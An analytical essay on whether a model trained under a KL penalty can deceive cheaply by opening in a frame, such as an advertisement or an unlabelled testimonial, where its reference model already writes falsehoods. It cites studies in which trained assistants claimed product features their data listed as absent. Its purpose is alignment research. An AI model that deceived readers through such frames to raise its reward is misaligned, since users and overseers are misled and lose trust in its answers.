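# Can a trained model deceive cheaply under a KL penalty by first entering a context where its reference model deceives?

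## What does a KL penalty charge a model for?

A KL penalty reduces a language model's reward during training in proportion to how far the probabilities of its answers have moved from those of an earlier, fixed model. Developers add it so that a model trained to please a judge does not drift into text that merely happens to score well. The penalty measures only probability, so tying a model to an earlier one that rarely deceives may not keep it honest. If the model opens its answer like a short story or a sales pitch, the earlier model would also write false sentences from there, so writing them may add very little to the penalty. Whether a model can really deceive this way with little penalty depends first on what the penalty applies to.

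### Training by reward

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. A model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x, is called a policy and written π(y|x).

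Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set out a method that much later work builds on. They showed people four candidate texts at a time, asked which was best, and trained a second network to predict the choices. That network, the reward model, gives any answer a score, r(x, y). The policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The judge, meaning whatever supplies the score, can also be a person or another AI system.

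The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. A reward model has learned from a limited sample of text, so a policy trained to score well can end up producing answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists examples: repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe a problem that would remain even with a perfect reward model. A policy that maximises expected score alone puts all its probability on the single best-scoring answer, and so loses the variety of the text it learned from.

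So developers keep a frozen model from before this stage, the reference model ρ, and charge the policy for departing from it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a model that had already learned from human-written summaries. They gave two reasons for the charge: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers close to those that the reward model saw in its own training. (By Lambert's account the KL charge is still the most popular restraint of its kind in 2026, though Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that some recent developers leave it out.)

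### The objective and its unit

Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers to prompts from the training set. KL(π ‖ ρ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference. The KL coefficient β is a positive number that sets how much this divergence counts against the score. At β = 0.1, each unit of divergence offsets 0.1 points of score. As β goes from tiny to huge, training goes from optimizing almost only the score to barely changing the policy.

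The divergence is an average log-ratio:

KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))], with y drawn from π

The KL divergence is an average over answers drawn from the policy. The quantity averaged is the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the policy than under the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe an observer who sees the output and wonders which of the two models produced it. If the policy produced it, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for this that the observer should expect to get.

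Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives A with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.99. A policy that always gives A has a KL divergence from the reference of log(1/0.01) = log 100, or about 4.6 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.46 points of reward, so if the judge scores A half a point above B, the reward gained by switching to A exceeds the penalty.

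The same calculation applies to any event. Making an event of probability p certain adds a penalty of log(1/p) nats, which grows slowly as p falls. For an answer that the reference gives once in ten thousand times, the penalty is 9.2 nats, only double that for the one-in-a-hundred answer. Raising the probability of A from 0.01 to 0.5, rather than to 1, adds only 1.6 nats. Removing A entirely adds a hundredth of a nat, so a penalty of this kind does little to prevent the removal of a rare behaviour.

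The penalty here is the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own answers. It is large when the policy puts a lot of probability on answers to which the reference gives little, and it adds no separate penalty for answers the policy neglects. The forward KL averages over the reference's answers instead, and in the example it would be infinite, because the policy never gives the answer that the reference gives 99 times in 100. Reverse KL is also practical because, as *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains, training already generates answers from the policy, so the average takes almost no extra computation.

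Ziegler and colleagues ran one set of experiments with a KL target of 8 nats on continuations 24 tokens long. A model could reach that total by shifting its distribution slightly at every token, by a third of a nat each, or by making one event certain when the reference would produce it only about once in 3,000 tries.

### The price of each token

Eight nats can go to one place or to many because the divergence of a whole answer splits into a sum over its tokens. The rule behind the split is the chain rule for KL divergence, a textbook result. For two variables, as *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states it, the divergence between two joint distributions equals the divergence on the first variable plus the expected divergence on the second given the first. Apply that again and again along an answer of T tokens, and the result is

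KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[ Σₜ KL( π(·|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ ρ(·|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ], with t running from 1 to T and y drawn from π

Sequence KL is the expected sum of token-level KLs (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*).

The KL penalty compares the two models at position t given the same preceding text, which the policy wrote. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) observe in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that this is not a separate choice, because a reverse KL over whole sequences already requires the text to come from the model in training. The formula does not include what the reference would have written at position t if it had written the answer from the beginning.

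In Lambert's sample code, for example, only the policy generates text. Once its answer is complete, the policy and the reference model each compute a log-probability for every token in it. The code sums each model's log-probabilities and subtracts one total from the other.

Suppose a prompt arrives in English and the reference would begin its reply with a French word one time in a hundred. A policy that always begins in French incurs a KL penalty of 4.6 nats at the first token. The penalty for a French second word depends on the first word. After a French first word, the reference might continue in French with probability 0.98, and making that certain adds 0.02 nats. After an English first word, the reference might switch to French with probability 0.001, and making that certain adds 6.9 nats. (These probabilities are invented, but the same calculation works for any others.) Because the policy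 picks the first word, it can influence the penalty on the second.

Each token therefore adds its own term to the KL penalty and also changes the terms that all later tokens will add. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects exactly in the gradient of the sequence KL, the quantity that determines which way training adjusts the model. One part of the gradient covers the effect on the current token's distribution, and the other covers the effect on the divergence at all later positions.

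Real training code does not always include the second part. Tang and Munos examined common implementations and showed that a loss computed token by token yields at best a partial gradient, because it ignores how a token affects later divergence. With such a loss, the gradient from the KL term does not reflect how an opening token changes the penalties on later tokens, so the training updates can differ from what the objective implies. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, find that the older practice of subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward does give the correct gradient, provided that the answers are sampled from the current policy.

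### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution. If training could choose any distribution at all over answers, it would choose

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes two lines. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/ρ) + β log Z, and put that into the objective. The terms in ρ cancel, and what remains is β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on the policy, and the second is greatest, at zero, when π equals π*.

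So the optimal policy's probability for each answer is the reference's probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the trained policy as the posterior. β sets the weight of the evidence, and the update is modest when the penalty is strong, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes.

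If the judge now scores answer A one point higher than answer B, A's odds increase by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1, and its probability rises from 1 percent to 2.7 percent. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and A's probability rises from 1 percent to 99.6 percent. The two answers are equally likely when A's score advantage is β · log 99, or about 4.6β, which matches the penalty in the earlier example.

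The formula has no term for truth. If an honest answer and a deceptive one get the same score, training leaves their relative odds as they were in the reference. If the judge scores the deceptive answer slightly higher, only its low probability under the reference, given the prompt, limits how often the trained model gives it.

A real network only approximates this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so in some runs they adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence. The formula is a good guide to the direction in which training pushes a model, but it is less reliable for predicting where a particular run will stop.

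### What an honest reference should buy

Here, an answer is deceptive if it leads its reader to believe something that the model has grounds to think false. Carefully chosen true sentences can therefore be deceptive, and a false sentence may not be if the reader takes it as make-believe. "Grounds" means information available to the model, for instance in the prompt or in what it answers when asked plainly. An error that the model has no means of recognising is not deceptive. The definition does not require an intention to mislead, so applying it does not depend on whether language models have intentions.

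Anchoring is meant to keep deception rare. If the reference almost never deceives, every deceptive answer is improbable under it, so a policy that made such answers common would diverge from the reference by many nats. With β high enough, the KL penalty should exceed any extra score a fallible judge gives to a pleasing falsehood, and deception should stay about as rare as it was.

Cohen and colleagues accept the general form of this argument for a reference that people can trust, but doubt that it holds for one that only imitates someone trustworthy, as a model trained to predict human text does. If an author never deceives, an imitator that has seen too little of the author to rule deception out might give it a probability of 1 percent. The imitator would still do very well on the measure used in imitation training, because the author's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. Yet a policy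 that deceives 1 percent of the time has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the author. A policy that deceives every time has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator, which depends on the imitator's uncertainty and not on how firmly the author would have refused.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator in situations that its data never covered. After an unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while its total divergence from the imitator, over everything it does afterwards, stays under a fixed bound. The bound is low when a short program can describe the event and the reward, and it rises only extremely slowly with more data from the trusted author.

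## How can a few opening tokens make a long deception cheap?

Deception can also incur only a small KL penalty with an ordinary reference model, without an idealised imitator or an unprecedented event. If some opening makes false statements likely under the reference model, then false statements after that opening add little divergence, just as a second French word added little after a first.

A frame is text that indicates what kind of text follows, such as fiction, advocacy or a sales pitch. The KL penalty for a framed deception has two parts. The entry penalty is the divergence due to producing the frame, and the continuation penalty is the divergence due to making deceptive statements after it.

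### The price of an advertisement

Take an invented example. A user asks whether a food supplement is worth buying, and each answer runs to 400 tokens and makes ten factual claims about the product. Every claim has a true version and a false, flattering version, and the model gives the true one when someone asks plainly. The reference opens its answer like an advertisement with probability 0.01. In an advertisement each claim is false with probability 0.8, and in any other answer with probability 0.05, in both cases independently of the other claims. (Nobody measured these numbers. They only make the arithmetic concrete.)

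P is the probability under the reference model given this prompt, f is the event that the answer opens like an advertisement, and D is the event that all ten claims are false.

Consider a policy that always opens like an advertisement and then continues exactly as the reference would. After the opening, the policy and the reference give every next token the same probability, so those positions add nothing to the divergence. All of it falls on the opening, which turns an event of probability 0.01 into a certainty:

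entry cost = −log P(f) = log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats

On average, this policy already makes eight false claims out of ten, compared with about 0.6 out of ten for the reference model. The false claims themselves add nothing to the KL penalty.

Only 11 percent of its answers get all ten claims wrong, though. A policy that does so every time has to depart from the reference a little at each claim. Raising the probability of a false claim from 0.8 to 1 costs log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, and there are ten claims:

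continuation cost = −log P(D given f) = 10 · log(1/0.8) ≈ 2.2 nats

The KL penalty for the framed route is therefore about 6.8 nats. In an ordinary answer, the penalty is log 20, or 3.0 nats, for each false claim, and about 30 nats for ten.

The chain rule lets us add the two parts. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that this requires training not to discount the future, so that a nat at token 400 counts as much as a nat at token 1. They use no discounting for language models. With discounting, later divergence would count for less, and the KL penalty for entering the frame, which comes at the start, would weigh more heavily against the frame.

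The KL penalty for entering a frame also depends on how much of the wording the policy fixes. The probability of 0.01 covers every way of opening like an advertisement. If the policy always wrote one particular first sentence, which might have a probability of one in a hundred million, it would incur a penalty of 18.4 nats. The penalty stays low when the policy varies its advertisements as the reference does. An opening with zero probability under the reference would carry an infinite penalty, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that neural language models usually give every token some probability, although the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. So a policy can nearly always enter a frame, with a penalty that ranges from trivial to prohibitive.

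### From which claim does the frame save anything?

For an answer with n claims, all of them false, the framed route costs 4.6 + 0.22n nats and the ordinary route about 3.0n. The two are equal at

n = log(1/P(f)) / log(0.8/0.05) ≈ 4.6/2.8 ≈ 1.7

The frame therefore increases the KL divergence from the reference when the answer makes one false claim, but reduces it when the answer makes two or more. The table gives the divergence in nats with and without the frame, and the lowest divergence any policy could achieve while making every claim false. It also gives the share of the reference's entirely false answers that are advertisements.

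| Claims, all false | Advertisement | Ordinary answer | Lowest possible | Share of advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.83 | 3.01 | 2.86 | 14% |
| 2 | 5.05 | 6.00 | 4.72 | 72% |
| 3 | 5.27 | 9.00 | 5.25 | 98% |
| 5 | 5.72 | 14.99 | 5.72 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 6.84 | 29.97 | 6.84 | over 99.9% |

A rarer frame takes more claims to reduce the total KL, but not many more. If the reference opened like an advertisement only once in a million answers, entering the frame would add 13.8 nats, and the total would be lower than without the frame from the fifth claim onward.

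For long deceptions, the total KL depends more on how close to certain the false claims become once the frame is in place than on how rare the frame is. Suppose the advertisement only doubled the probability of a false claim, from 0.05 to 0.1. Using it would lower the total KL only from the seventh claim onward, and the advertisement and ten false claims together would still add 27.6 nats, only slightly less than the same claims in an ordinary answer.

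Over 400 tokens, the framed route averages 0.017 nats per token, compared with 0.075 for the ordinary route. Most of the framed route's divergence comes from the opening. If the opening takes 20 tokens, those average 0.23 nats each and the remaining 380 average 0.006. The framed route would fit the whole ten-claim advertisement within the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set as a target for only 24 tokens.

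### No frame beats the price of deception itself

A short proof shows why framing is not a loophole in the arithmetic of KL divergence, though a calculation like this can make it look like one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the proof for answers that a checker accepts, but it works for any event.

Let E be an event, and let π be a policy whose answers all belong to E. For any such answer, the reference's probability is P(E) times the answer's conditional probability given E. The log-ratio of the policy to the reference therefore equals the log-ratio of the policy to the conditioned reference, plus log(1/P(E)). Averaging over the policy's answers gives

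KL(π ‖ ρ) = KL(π ‖ ρ(·|E)) + log(1/P(E))

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only if the policy equals the reference conditioned on E. So any policy that stays within E has a KL divergence from the reference of at least log(1/P(E)).

Now let E be the event that the answer opens with the frame (f) and makes ten false claims (D). The minimum KL is −log P(f and D), which is the sum of −log P(f) for entering the frame and −log P(D given f) for deceiving after it. If E requires only deception, with or without the frame, the minimum is −log P(D). The framed route's minimum cannot be lower than this, because every answer that has the frame and deceives is an answer that deceives. It is higher by −log P(f given D), which depends only on the share of the reference's deceptive answers that open with this frame.

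In the ten-claim example, the excess is almost zero because all but about one in eleven billion of the reference's fully false answers are advertisements. With a single claim, only 14 percent of the false answers are advertisements, so always using the frame produces an excess of 2 nats.

Deception required only 6.8 nats of KL divergence all along, because the reference model already deceives in its advertisements, so the frame does not lower the requirement. Deception takes 30 nats only when the trained model avoids the one kind of text in which the reference usually deceives. If a developer sampled a few dozen answers, saw only ordinary ones, and used their error rate to estimate the divergence needed for ten false claims, the estimate would be 23 nats too high.

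Suppose the reference's deceptive answers divide equally among four frames: advertisements, short stories, debate speeches and fake testimonials. The identity implies that a deceptive policy using only one frame has a KL divergence log 4, or 1.4 nats, higher than one using all four in the reference's proportions. The deceptive policy with the lowest KL divergence would therefore vary its frames, and someone looking for one telltale opening would catch only a quarter of its answers.

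### Why the cost comes early

Among policies that always deceive, the one with the smallest KL penalty is the reference model conditioned on deception (D). By Bayes' rule, its probability for each next token is the reference's probability multiplied by the factor by which that token changes the reference's chance of completing the deception. The log-ratio between the policy and the reference at each token is the logarithm of this factor, and these logarithms sum to −log P(D) over a full answer.

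In the example, the log-probability of ten false claims starts at −6.8 and rises to −2.2 once the advertisement has begun. Each false claim then raises it by 0.22, until it reaches zero at the tenth. About two thirds of the KL penalty comes from the opening, before the answer contains anything false.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for the optimal policy at any KL coefficient. The policy multiplies the reference's probability for a token by exp(Q/β) and rescales. Here Q is a kind of average over the ways the reference might continue from that token:

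Q = β · log E[exp(r/β)], with the continuations drawn from the reference

Because the formula averages exponentials, a few high-scoring continuations can dominate the average. A token that brings no reward itself can therefore become much more likely if the reference model sometimes follows it with text that the judge scores highly. If the judge gives one extra point for ten false claims and β is 0.1, the formula raises the probability of opening like an advertisement from 0.01 to 0.96.

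### A lie can be its own frame

An advertisement announces itself, but the argument does not need an announcement. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved speaker and a well-behaved one. In the present case, write

ρ = α · ρ_D + (1 − α) · ρ_H

where ρ_D is a deceptive speaker, ρ_H an honest one, and α the weight of the deceptive speaker before the answer begins. The reference's probability for any answer is then at least α times the deceptive speaker's probability for it. So the log-ratio between the deceptive speaker and the reference never exceeds log(1/α), for any answer, and neither does its average:

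KL(ρ_D ‖ ρ) ≤ log(1/α)

Length does not appear in the bound. If α is one in a thousand, a policy that imitates the deceptive speaker has a divergence of at most 6.9 nats, whether it writes a paragraph or a book. Wolf and colleagues show that the cost is exactly log(1/α) when the two speakers never produce the same text. (The theorem of Cohen and colleagues relies on a similar mixture, over programs, some of which switch to seeking reward after a new event.)

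The bound applies to a policy that imitates the speaker exactly, including any true statements the speaker makes. A policy that deceives more consistently than the speaker adds further KL divergence, like the 0.22 nats per claim in the advertisement, and that part does grow with length.

A lie can work as a frame. Suppose the example is changed so that nothing at the start of the answer reveals the speaker. The deceptive speaker has weight 0.01 and makes each claim false with probability 0.8. The honest speaker has weight 0.99 and gets each claim wrong with probability 0.05. The deceptive speaker is therefore 16 times as likely to make a given claim false, so each false claim multiplies the odds of that speaker by 16. The deceptive speaker's weight rises from 1 percent to 14 percent after one false claim, 72 percent after two, and 98 percent after three.

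Making the first claim false therefore adds 2.86 nats to the KL penalty, the second 1.87, the third 0.53, the fourth 0.25, and each later one about 0.22. The total for ten false claims is 6.8 nats, the same as for the advertisement. The early lies make later ones more likely under the reference model, as the advertisement's opening did, even though this answer has no opening that marks it as a sales pitch or any other kind of text.

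The figure of 30 nats therefore depends heavily on the claims being independent. It holds if the reference model assigns each false claim in an ordinary answer the same low probability, however many came before. If a hidden speaker accounts for the false claims instead, the ordinary-looking route can incur as small a KL penalty as the advertisement. If the reference tends to correct itself after an error, each further lie would add a larger penalty than the last.

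Wolf and colleagues measured something close to this fall in the KL penalty. They fine-tuned a copy of Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model on the negative side of the trait agreeableness. They then sampled text from the copy and measured how far its next sentence diverged from the original model's, given the same sampled text so far. The divergence fell roughly in a straight line over the first three sentences, then approached zero. The trait was not deception, and the fine-tuned copy is only a proxy for a speaker within the chat model, so the result supports the mechanism more than any particular number for dishonesty.

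Their estimates suggest that these opening tokens may not be cheap, though. For traits like this one in the Llama family, they put log(1/α) between 18 and 30 nats. In their setting, users supply the misleading text, so overcoming the model's early resistance takes only a few sentences of typing. A policy in training has to generate those sentences itself and incur the divergence. At β = 0.1, a divergence of 18 nats on entry subtracts 1.8 points from the reward.

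The mixture bound is only as informative as the weight used in it. Any reference model can be described as a mixture of its deceptive answers, with weight P(D), and its other answers. If the reference's errors are independent slips, that weight is about one in ten trillion, and the bound is again 30 nats. Only measurement can settle how much weight real reference models put on persistent deception.

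### How much reward does it take?

Whether the optimal policy deceives depends on the size of the KL penalty for deceiving relative to the reward. Suppose the judge gives an answer with ten false claims one point more than any other answer. The optimal policy's log-odds of giving such an answer are then the reference's log-odds plus 1/β, as with answers A and B earlier. This rule also follows from a more general formula that Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) derive for all-or-nothing rewards in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*.

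The reference model makes ten false claims in about one of every 930 answers, a log-odds of −6.8. Deception earns one extra point of reward, so training to the optimum adds 1/β to the log-odds. At β = 0.1, this adds 10, which raises the log-odds to 3.2, and the optimal policy deceives in 96 percent of answers. At β = 0.2, it adds only 5, and the policy deceives in 14 percent. At β = 0.5, the policy deceives in less than 1 percent. The rate reaches 50 percent near β = 0.146, where the one-point reward gain equals β times 6.8 nats.

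If the reference produced no advertisements, only ordinary answers with independent slips, the halfway point would fall to β = 0.033. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would then make ten false claims in about two of every billion answers. For any β between 0.033 and 0.146, the optimal policy mostly deceives only because 1 percent of the reference's answers are advertisements.

Deceiving only some of the time is cheaper than one might expect. If a policy deceives with probability μ and otherwise follows the reference's proportions, Dymetman's formula for its divergence is

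μ · log(μ/P(D)) + (1 − μ) · log((1 − μ)/(1 − P(D)))

Deceiving in half of all answers requires a KL divergence of 2.7 nats, well under half of the 6.8 required to deceive in every answer, and deceiving in one answer out of ten requires 0.36. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy diverges from its reference by only 0.54 nats for a 400-token answer, yet one answer in seven consists entirely of false claims. A low average KL is therefore weak evidence that a policy is still as honest as its reference.

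The training objective can also weaken the penalty even if β stays the same. Some developers reward a model for succeeding at least once in k attempts at a prompt, so that it keeps exploring hard problems. Matrenok and colleagues prove that this objective has the same optimum as ordinary training with β divided by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. When p is small, the divisor is close to k. If success means fooling the judge with ten false claims and β = 0.2, going from one attempt to four raises the optimal rate of deception from 14 to about 33 percent.

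### What the percentages assume

The calculation assumes a constant reward gain, independent claims, and training that finds the optimum. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly, and not all departures favour the policy's developers.

The gain of one point assumes that the judge scores a false claim in an advertisement the same as in a plain answer. If it gave less credit for false claims in advertisements, the gain would shrink and could disappear. The all-or-nothing reward is also unrealistic. If the judge instead adds 0.1 points for each false claim, so that ten are still worth one point, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 opens like an advertisement in 96 percent of its answers and makes 8.9 false claims on average. At β = 0.2 it opens that way in 32 percent of its answers and averages 3.4 false claims, compared with 0.6 for the reference model. With graded rewards, the policy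 therefore still often uses the advertising frame when the penalty is strong enough to make perfect deception uncommon.

Assuming that claims within the frame are independent understates the danger. Real advertisements probably vary, with some entirely honest and others entirely false. In the extreme case, where 80 percent of advertisements get every claim wrong and the rest get none wrong, the KL from continuing with ten false claims is 0.22 nats instead of 2.2. The optimal rate of deception at β = 0.2 then rises from 14 to 54 percent.

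Actual training can miss the optimum. Zhao stresses that PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, only approximates it, by sampling answers and making updates of limited size. Dymetman adds that a network may be unable to represent the optimal distribution, and that a small β can then push it towards a handful of rewarded answers. His example is a model small enough for exact calculation. It writes sequences of three symbols and is rewarded when the first matches the last, but it chooses each symbol based only on the previous one. Nine sequences earn the reward, but at β = 0.1 the trained model put 97 percent of its probability on one of them. Even a model that could represent the optimum collapsed like this at small β, though starting from a solution for a larger β reduced the problem.

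In the supplement example, such a collapse would mean that the model repeats a single advertisement almost word for word. Its KL divergence would be well above 6.8 nats, because the reference model is far less likely to produce one particular text than to produce some advertisement. The lower bound would still hold, but a developer could not infer from the trained policy's KL divergence how much the deception itself required, since most of the total would come from the loss of variety.

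Training also has to sample deceptive answers before it can reinforce them, and the advertisement frame makes them easier to find regardless of the size of the penalty. The reference produces a fully false advertisement about once in 930 answers to this prompt, so a run that samples thousands of answers to similar prompts will probably include several. An ordinary answer with ten independent false claims would appear about once in ten trillion samples. A judge that rewards each false claim separately makes the search even easier, because the average advertisement contains eight.

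## Which frames still leave the reader deceived?

The supplement example treats every false claim in an advertisement as a deception, which is reasonable for advertisements but not for every text in which a reference model writes false sentences. Almost every sentence of a short story is false, so once a story is under way, ten more false sentences add almost nothing to the KL penalty. But they don't deceive a reader who knows the text is a story, because that reader doesn't believe them.

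The main objection to the argument about framing is that a visible frame may keep the reader from being deceived, and it may also remove the reward for deceiving. If someone asks about a supplement and the answer is labeled "short story", the judge may give no extra credit for praising the supplement. Entering the frame then adds 4.6 nats of KL without increasing the reward.

Training teaches a model to deceive through a frame only if the judge rewards the false claims and the reader believes them. If the judge rewards claims that no reader believes, the model learns to write too many stories, which is a nuisance rather than a deception. Training does not push the policy towards claims that get no extra credit from the judge, even if readers believe them.

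### When a frame cancels an assertion

If a character in a novel says, "These capsules cured my arthritis," hardly anyone would call the novelist a liar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) describes several accounts that could explain why. Thomas Carson holds that people lie only in contexts where they guarantee the truth of what they say, and a novelist gives no such guarantee. Don Fallis at first defined a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false, made where a norm against such statements is in force. Andreas Stokke holds that asserting something means proposing that everyone in the conversation accept it, and a novelist does not propose that about the capsules.

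These are accounts of lying, and deception is both narrower and wider. It is narrower because it requires that someone end up with a false belief, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. It is wider because it does not require an assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a novelist who wants the audience to take the novel for a true story in disguise. If the audience believes the story, the novelist has deceived them, though philosophers who think that lying requires assertion would not call this a lie. Deception also includes palters, which are misleading true statements, such as praise for a fund's past returns that leaves out its risks. A speaker can also deceive someone who is only listening in.

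A frame therefore protects a reader only if the reader knows about it and applies it to the sentence in question. The four kinds of frame below differ in how well they meet these conditions.

| Frame | What the reader knows | What the judge knows | Entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed fiction | That the text is invented | That the text is invented | Falls on the policy |
| Persuasive register | That the text takes a side | That the text takes a side, but perhaps not which claims are false | Falls on the policy |
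| Frame in unread reasoning | Nothing | Nothing | Falls on the policy if the penalty covers the reasoning |
| Frame supplied by the user | Everything, if the reader wrote the prompt; otherwise perhaps nothing | Depends on whether it sees the prompt | Zero |

### Labelled fiction, and labels that get lost

The objection mostly succeeds for clearly labelled fiction, because the label shows both the reader and the judge that the story isn't meant to be believed.

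Even if the judge discounts labelled stories, the policy can still shift to unlabelled ones, which a reader would take as testimonials. Suppose the reference answers 1 percent of questions about the supplement with a first-person story of someone who took it, and nine in ten of these stories are labelled as invented. As in the advertisements, each claim in a story is false with probability 0.8. If the judge gives its extra point only to unlabelled stories with ten false claims, the KL needed to enter the context rises from 4.6 to 6.9 nats. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy still gives such an answer about 70 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the advertisements.

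Labels can also disappear after the model has written them. A label usually stands at the top of a text, and people quote from the middle. A search engine might show two sentences of the story, or an assistant might summarise it as "users report less joint pain". Roy Sorensen's account of assertion helps to explain why such excerpts mislead. He counts a statement as an assertion only if someone with access to nothing else might believe it, and many sentences in a realistic story would pass that test when quoted alone.

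Whether training encourages this depends on what the judge scores. If the judge scores the whole answer, including the label, any deception of later readers is a side effect that the reward did not favour. If it scores a shortened version, or splits the answer into claims and rates each separately, the label may be lost before scoring. The policy then still incurs the KL penalty for entering the frame, but it is rewarded as if it had made the claim without the label.

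### Persuasion, where claims still count as claims

Readers know that an advertisement is meant to sell something, so they discount some of what it says. Few people believe a café's advertisement when it says the coffee is the best in the world. But if the same advertisement says the coffee contains no caffeine, most readers will believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists an untruthful statement in a magazine advertisement among ordinary examples of lying to a general audience.

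In some persuasive settings, speakers don't guarantee the truth even of their factual statements. Carson's example is a negotiation between two hardened bargainers who routinely misstate their limits. Each knows that the other does this, and knows that the other knows it, so neither takes "that is the highest I can go" as a guarantee. Someone asking an assistant about a supplement has no such understanding with it. Knowing that an answer is enthusiastic does not tell them which of its ten claims are false.

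The judge often has the same difficulty. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied a shopping assistant that had a table of product features, while the customer could see only the prices. The customer asked for a particular feature, and the researchers varied whether the table listed it as present, absent or unknown for the cheapest item. They compared Llama-3-8b, a small open model from Meta, before and after training on feedback about users' immediate satisfaction.

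Where the table said that the feature was absent, the share of answers claiming it was present rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. Where the table gave no value, the share rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. The rise for absent features fits the definition of deception used here most directly, because the model had the true answer in its prompt. In the unknown cases, the claim might be true, but a customer who hears "yes" also wrongly concludes that the assistant has this information.

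To measure what the model believed, Liang and colleagues also put the same facts to it as multiple-choice questions and looked at its answer probabilities. After training, the model's claims lost much of their connection to those beliefs, but the beliefs themselves stayed comparatively accurate, so training had not simply confused it. Customers gave the top satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent of the trained model's answers, which the researchers report as a 48 percent increase.

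Paltering became more common too, and more costly to customers. The estimated loss from an answer that paltered rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale of how good the customer's choice was, while the loss from unverified claims stayed near 0.55. This matters for any judge that checks sentences one at a time, since every sentence of a palter can pass. (The labels behind these estimates are rough. When the researchers asked people to label such answers, agreement between them was low, though an AI labeller usually matched the majority.)

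The shopping experiment shows that a judge can reward deception heavily, but nobody told the assistant to write a sales pitch, so it does not show that a frame lowered the KL penalty for deceiving. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write openly persuasive text: sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. Another language model played twenty customers, voters or users, who each read two versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning versions. In a second variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

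The table gives the percentage of texts that an AI checker flagged. For sales, it looked for unfair or deceptive selling. For elections and social media, it looked for figures that did not appear in the source.

| Task | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Sales | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
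| Elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Elections | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Social media | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 57 percent more misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches. That was a rise from about 9 flagged pitches to about 15 in a test set of 1,024 products, and Qwen's pitches barely won more sales. Llama's social media posts became more accurate. With a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar traits instead of short biographies, misrepresentation in sales pitches rose again, but the rate of invented figures in campaign speeches did not change on average. The gain in appeal carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

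The effect occurs in some tasks but is far smaller than in the shopping experiment, likely in part because the prompts told the models to stay true to the source. The training losses also contain no KL term, so the results show what audiences reward, not what a penalty would have prevented. Still, the audience saw only the two texts. When one trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, a customer could not have known that the product listing never mentioned silicone.

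### Frames that the user supplies

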